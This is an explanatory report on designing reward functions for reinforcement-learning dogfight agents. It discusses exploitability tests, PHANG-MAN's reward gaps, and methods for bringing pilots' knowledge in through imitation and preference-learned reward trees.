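Even a policy trained in a large league can have weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter test for two-player games, in which researchers freeze the finished policy and train a new agent solely to beat it. Almost all the policies from two-player training, including one trained in a league, were harder to exploit than a policy trained without a learning opponent, but the new agents still beat the league-trained policy about 94 percent of the time.

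Falco faced an informal version of this test. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) reports that a gamer called Sungho lost his first few fights against Falco, changed his approach and shot it down once in five fights. Heron credited human adaptability and real-time learning, which Falco lacked. One kill doesn't show that he found a reliable weakness, but an enemy that fights the same frozen policy for weeks would have many more chances to look for one.

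To expose recklessness, a designer could train a challenger to punish head-on attacks by aiming accurately and holding course. The results should then list mutual kills separately, because a score that counts only wins could make the policy under test look successful even when both aircraft are destroyed in the same pass.

### When the selector's reward favours the aggressive shooter

PHANG-MAN's hierarchy gives the agent a cautious option but doesn't require the agent to use it. The selector will choose the aggressive shooter whenever its estimate of total reward is higher for that policy, and the selector's reward has no term for losing the aircraft.

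Suppose Blue and Red fly at each other from 5,000 feet, closing at 1,500 feet per second. If both aim perfectly until they meet, the selector gains about 63 points for Blue's hits and loses about 123 for exposure, before discounting. But if Red holds its aim for only 40 percent of the approach, the exposure penalty falls to about 49 points, for a net gain of 14. By the simulator's damage formula, Blue would lose about a third of its full health, so it would survive if undamaged but be destroyed if it had only 20 percent left.

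The selector can't distinguish these two cases because the team left Blue's own health, as well as Red's, out of the agent's inputs. A badly damaged aircraft therefore fights like an undamaged one in the same position and at the same speed. Adding health to the inputs would let the selector become more cautious as damage builds up, but it would still need an incentive to do so, such as a penalty for being destroyed.

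Unlike a single policy, the hierarchy would let an operator block the aggressive shooter, and the selector would then take the higher-scoring of the two remaining policies. Lockheed's own tests give some reason to doubt that this would make the agent safer. Versions 3 and 4 each had two flying policies and differed only in the shooter. The version with the conservative shooter won 159 fights and lost 92, while the one with the aggressive shooter won 136 and lost 73.

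Each policy was trained only once, so the difference may not be reliable, but it has a plausible explanation. The aggressive shooter's exposure penalty is heaviest at close range, where Red's gun does the most damage, so this policy may be better at avoiding lethal shots.

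## What expert pilots contribute to the reward

Lockheed Martin's engineers could tell from test results which version of PHANG-MAN won most often, but not whether a pilot would consider its flying good. They consulted people with flying experience while designing the rewards and again after the policies had trained. Other researchers have tried to capture pilots' knowledge through measures of mission success, recorded flights and comparisons between flights.

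### The control zone and the playbacks

The control zone is a pilots' concept that became a reward term. Pope and colleagues say that insights from fighter pilots helped them design the control-zone policy's reward, which depends on both angles, distance, closure rate and height above the hard deck. A pilot can name these quantities and say which values are good, but would find it much harder to say how many points to deduct for a bad angle at 800 feet. The engineers had to choose those numbers, which determine how an agent treats a head-on pass.

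Gorton and colleagues describe a similar problem with the traditional way of building simulated opponents. Developers interview experts, draw up a conceptual model from the answers and program it as rules, and they can lose essential knowledge at each step. Turning a pilot's advice into a reward adds another risk, because the agent may find behaviour that scores well but that the pilot never meant to recommend.

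Lockheed's team checked for this by having a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch a few playbacks of the policies flying. The engineers then kept revising the reward functions. Pope and colleagues don't report what the reviewers objected to or which terms changed as a result. The team also revised the rewards using results from its agents' 25 test fights against each of five opponents, so it is unclear how much the reviewers contributed.

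Reviewers who watch a few playbacks can spot an agent's habits but will often miss an occasional fault. If an agent does something reckless in 5 percent of its fights, five randomly chosen playbacks have only a 23 percent chance of including an example, and a reviewer would have to watch 59 to raise that to 95 percent. Repeating the review was also slow, because a flying policy took up to a month to reach its best performance and the whole project lasted about a year. Engineers could use the reviewers' time better by showing them near-collisions and narrow wins instead of a random selection.

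### Mission success as a reward

An air force may already have a measure of mission success that could serve as the reward. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) proposes using the Defensive Counter Air Index, which estimates the probability of success in missions to establish a combat air patrol, a set flight pattern around a location. The agent would train in a simulator developed for the Brazilian Air Force and choose among six tactics that pilots would recognise, such as committing to a target, breaking away from a missile or supporting a missile until its own seeker takes over.

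A measure of patrol success could penalise a mutual kill without a separate term for the agent's own loss, because an aircraft that goes down with an intruder can no longer patrol. Whether the proposed index does so depends on how it weighs a lost aircraft against a lost intruder, which the proposal doesn't specify.

Adding the index to the reward at every step would encourage the agent to prolong a promising situation, so adding it only once, at the end of the mission, would be safer. Dantas and colleagues published a two-page plan without results. They hoped to compare the trained agent with a real pilot in the same simulator.

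### Recorded flights

A pilot who can't describe a skill may still be able to demonstrate it. In imitation learning, an agent trains on records of what an expert observed and did. Li and colleagues report that Sandström and colleagues trained a neural network this way on control signals from human pilots. Li and colleagues instead used the rule-based program mentioned earlier as their expert. It steers towards the opponent and launches a missile when it has a lock, and its 20 recorded fights contain nearly 30,000 pairs of situations and actions.

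Their method leaves the reward function unchanged and adds the recordings to the training objective. The agent minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{RL} + \alpha\lambda\,L_{BC}$$

where $L_{RL}$ falls as the agent's expected reward rises, and $L_{BC}$ measures how far its actions differ from the recorded ones. The constant $\alpha$, set to 10,000, balances the sizes of the two terms. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the agent imitates.

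In one version, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.0002 per training round. The adaptive version compares the agent's action with that of a network trained to copy the expert. It sets $\lambda$ to 1 if either of two estimates of future reward is higher for the expert's action, and to 0 otherwise. The table compares the adaptive version with imitation alone and with TD3, a standard algorithm similar to the one underlying the new method. It shows the percentage of fights in which the agent hit its opponent with a missile.

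| Training | Straight-flying opponent | Weaving opponent | Circling opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (TD3) | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Imitation only | 100 | 73 | 65 |
| Both (adaptive) | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |

Imitation alone works poorly when small errors take the agent into situations the recordings don't cover. Gorton and colleagues describe a remedy in which the expert provides more examples for the situations the agent reaches. A safety pilot who takes over during a flight test could also provide such examples.

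Li and colleagues say that their agent outperformed the expert data. It earned more reward against the straight-flying and weaving opponents, but less against the circling one (an average of −1,187 points, compared with the expert's −931). The expert's recorded success rate is 100 percent because the researchers collected only successful fights.

The adaptive version can discard a pilot's example of avoiding a mutual kill, because its estimates of future reward come from training on the reward function. If that function has a kamikaze incentive, the estimates may favour ramming over the pilot's decision to break off. The method then sets $\lambda$ to 0, and the example loses its influence where the agent needs it. Demonstrations can help an agent find a good tactic sooner, but in this design they can't correct a flawed reward function.

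Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the expert's reward function from the demonstrations. Gorton and colleagues consider this useful when the expert isn't always optimal, or when the agent's aircraft has different capabilities. But pilots can fly the same way for very different reasons. A pilot who breaks off 500 feet from an opponent may be obeying a training rule, avoiding debris or saving the aircraft for a second enemy. Only some of these reasons should guide an agent in war, and the recording alone doesn't show which ones the pilot had.

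### Choosing the better of two flights

People often find it easier to choose between two examples than to score each one. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues from the University of Bristol and the defence company Thales use such choices to build a reward function for handling fast jets. They argue that experts "know good handling when they see it, but cannot directly express why".

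Their method first gives each flight a total score that fits the judge's choices as closely as possible. If flights A and B have scores $G_A$ and $G_B$, the judge prefers A with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-(G_A - G_B)/\beta]}$$

where $\beta$ describes how inconsistent the judge is. The method then divides the situations in the flights into groups with simple rules, such as whether the aircraft is below a certain altitude. Together, the rules form a tree, and each group at the end of a branch has its own reward per step. The algorithm adds the rule that corrects the most wrongly predicted choices, repeats this until no rule helps, and then removes rules that contribute too little. The agent flies again with the new reward, the judge compares the new flight with earlier ones, and the tree grows afresh.

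Bewley and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. The agent had to join another jet in formation, chase a randomly turning jet without dropping below a safe altitude, or approach a runway. After consulting engineers, they chose 30 features to describe each moment of flight, including distance, closing speed, g-force and changes in thrust. Each run used 200 flights and 1,000 comparisons.

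Agents trained on learned reward trees instead of the true reward typically lost 12 percent of the possible improvement over random flying in the formation task, 4 percent in the chase and 5 percent in the landing approach. Agents trained on neural network rewards lost at most 1.4 percent, but those reward functions are much harder to inspect.

Being able to inspect a combat reward function may be worth some loss of performance. The best tree for the chase had 17 groups, and its agent broke the altitude limit of 50 units in only 8 of 500 flights. An engineer reading the tree can see that it learned this limit but not the ideal following distance of 20 units, because none of its rules used a distance below 43.3. The engineer can also trace the low reward for flying too low to four flights and 49 comparisons, in all of which the flight that broke the limit was judged worse.

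The same approach could show how a dogfight reward treats head-on attacks. The 30 features don't include the adverse angle, but a tree could identify a nose-to-nose position by combining two that are included, the angle from the agent's nose to the other jet and the angle between the directions the two jets face. A pilot could then check whether the reward for that position was high or low before anyone trained an agent with it.

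No pilot took part in these experiments. The judge was a formula that the researchers wrote for each task and adjusted over several hours. *Reward Learning with Trees* also tested judges that made random errors, and performance remained good until about 20 percent of the choices were wrong. A later study, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also used simulated judges and left work with human experts for future research. The results show that the method can recover a known reward from choices, but they don't show that pilots' choices would produce a good reward.

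Real judges would also need time to watch the flights. The simulated flights lasted about 20 seconds, so a pilot who watched both flights in each of 1,000 comparisons at normal speed would need 11 hours. The method worked nearly as well with 250 comparisons, which would take under 3 hours. But with five-minute dogfights, even 250 comparisons would take more than 40 hours, so the designer would have to show short extracts and risk cutting out the consequences of a reckless move.

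### What a choice between fights says about a mutual kill

Comparisons could help with the hardest number in a combat reward, the penalty $D$ for the agent's own loss relative to the reward $K$ for a kill. Suppose pilots choose between fights that differ only in how they end. In 98 percent of cases they prefer a clean kill to a fight in which both aircraft survive, and in 88 percent they prefer that both survive rather than both go down. These percentages are invented. If survival for both scores 0, the formula gives

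$$K = \beta\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx 3.9\beta, \qquad D - K = \beta\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2.0\beta$$

so $D$ is about $1.5K$. In the report's first example of head-on and patient tactics, that penalty makes the patient tactic best. The pilots never had to name a number.

The pilots would still need to know the mission, including whether the aircraft is crewed or a cheap drone, so the designer should tell them before asking them to choose.

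The tree method would need changes before it could handle such a penalty. The reward for each group is an average of the per-step scores of the flights that pass through it, weighted by the time they spend there. The penalty for a single step therefore can't exceed the worst flight's score divided by its number of steps. That is a twentieth of the score in a 20-step task, but only one three-hundredth in a five-minute fight with one decision a second, so the agent would lose no more reward for a collision on the last step than for a second of bad flying. Bewley and colleagues had no reason to address this, because none of their tasks ended with the aircraft's destruction.

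The choices also don't determine whether the rewards per step should be positive or negative, so the designer has to decide. Bewley and colleagues made them all negative in the landing task to encourage the agent to finish, because ending the task usually meant success. A dogfight can also end in the agent's death, so an agent that loses points at every step may score higher by dying early. A designer who used reward trees for combat would probably have to add explicit values for a kill and a loss. Bewley and colleagues expect real applications to benefit from some hand-coded expert knowledge.

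### What pilots know that a win rate omits

A win rate leaves out things a pilot has to think about beyond the current fight, such as the fuel needed to get home, the next enemy and the wingman who would be left alone. Gorton and colleagues note that, depending on the mission, a fighter pilot must weigh the use of resources, the risk of detection through careless use of sensors, and safety. They describe a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a separate reward for each objective instead of adding them up at the start. This would let pilots and commanders discuss how much risk a kill justifies without interpreting a single score.

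Pilots also know how other people will expect the aircraft to behave. Gorton and colleagues note that realistic behaviour in air combat may mean following established doctrine and procedures. An agent that breaks a separation rule may win more simulated fights, but nobody could safely fly a training exercise with it.

A pilot may also notice when a tactic depends on something the simulator leaves out. For example, a pilot who has tried to keep sight of another jet in a hard turn would have reason to question a policy that relies on perfect information and steady aim until the aircraft are a few hundred feet from impact.

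A pilot's judgment that a tactic is artificial needs checking, because the tactic may only be unfamiliar. Even Banger, who lost to head-on attacks, saw a use for them in combat. The designer can test an objection by adding the missing feature, such as sensor error or debris, to the simulator and retraining the agent. If the tactic still works, either the objection was wrong or the tactic works for another reason. After the trials, Pope and colleagues planned to add imperfect information to their simulation as a step towards real aircraft.

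### The case for unaided discovery

Some of what pilots know is of little use to an uncrewed aircraft. They learn under rules that protect them and their training partners, and they fly within the limits of human eyesight and tolerance for g-forces. A reward that copies their preferences may impose these rules and limits on an agent that doesn't need them. The best example is the head-on gun attack, which Air Force rules exclude from training but which Heron's agent used to win the AlphaDogfight Trials. If Heron had asked reviewers to reject every attack that would break a training rule, it would have removed its agent's most successful tactic.

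DeMay and colleagues argue that an expert's reward terms narrow the search for the best policy. APL's strongest opponent, AlphaMav0, was intended to simulate an expert pilot but trained by self-play "without human input". The laboratory's simplest practice agent, Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The more advanced Bud FSM simulated a novice pilot by recognising the state of the fight and choosing a scripted response.

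APL trusted self-play for its most advanced agent, AlphaMav0, but DeMay and colleagues give no match results for it, so its performance can't be compared with that of agents that used pilots' advice. People still defined the score, the simulator's rules and the curriculum, so its training was not entirely "without human input".

Agents can rediscover some of what pilots know. DeMay and colleagues report that the leading teams' agents flew something like standard fighter manoeuvres after only four months. This is plausible, since many of those manoeuvres follow from geometry and how aircraft turn. But at least two of the eight teams had taken advice from fighter pilots, so the competition doesn't show how much the agents would have found by themselves.

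The final doesn't isolate the effect of pilots' advice either. Lockheed used pilots' insights and lost to Heron, but Heron shaped its reward too, and the two agents differed in many other ways. Lockheed's early break-off probably had little to do with anything pilots had requested.

Experts also disagree. Suppose half the judges would accept a mutual kill because the aircraft is an expendable drone, and the other half would always prefer that both aircraft survive. Pooling their choices makes the two outcomes tie, which sets $D$ equal to $K$. Neither group holds that view, and a larger panel wouldn't help. Reward-tree learning tolerated random errors in experiments, but this disagreement isn't random. Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward function for each expert and comparing them to find biases and inconsistencies. Here, the comparison would show that the judges disagree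 about the mission, and someone with authority over the mission could settle the question.

### Winning the game and flying with people

The success of a tactic that pilots don't practise is good evidence that their habits can lead them to overlook effective options. It is much weaker evidence about whether people can use the agent. DeMay and colleagues write that the aim is to bring AI in alongside human pilots, not to replace them, and that the trials were one way to build confidence in such systems. The trials measured who won, but they didn't test whether pilots could predict the actions of an agent flying beside them, or whether a student would learn anything from fighting it.

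Pilots want different behaviour from simulated agents depending on the training task. Källström and colleagues asked 25 pilots what such agents should be like, as reported by Gorton and colleagues. For basic training, the pilots considered it essential that agents behave in a fixed, predictable way. They wanted tactically advanced agents for practising procedures, and also agents that follow doctrine for full missions. They considered challenging opponents desirable only in these two settings. An agent that always kills a beginner at the first merge would rank first in a league table, but it would be nearly useless for teaching the turning fight that normally follows. Gorton and colleagues recommend that instructors be able to adjust an agent's aggression to suit the exercise and the trainee.

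A project can use self-play to search for tactics that nobody would have suggested, and then ask pilots which ones they would accept and why. The pilots' reasons determine what the engineers should change. If a pilot rejects a head-on pass because it breaks the 500-foot rule, the engineers can enforce the rule in exercises and ask a commander whether it should apply in combat. If the pilot is worried about debris, they should add debris to the simulator. If the pilot objects that the agent sacrificed an aircraft its wingman still needed, they should raise the penalty for losing its own aircraft.
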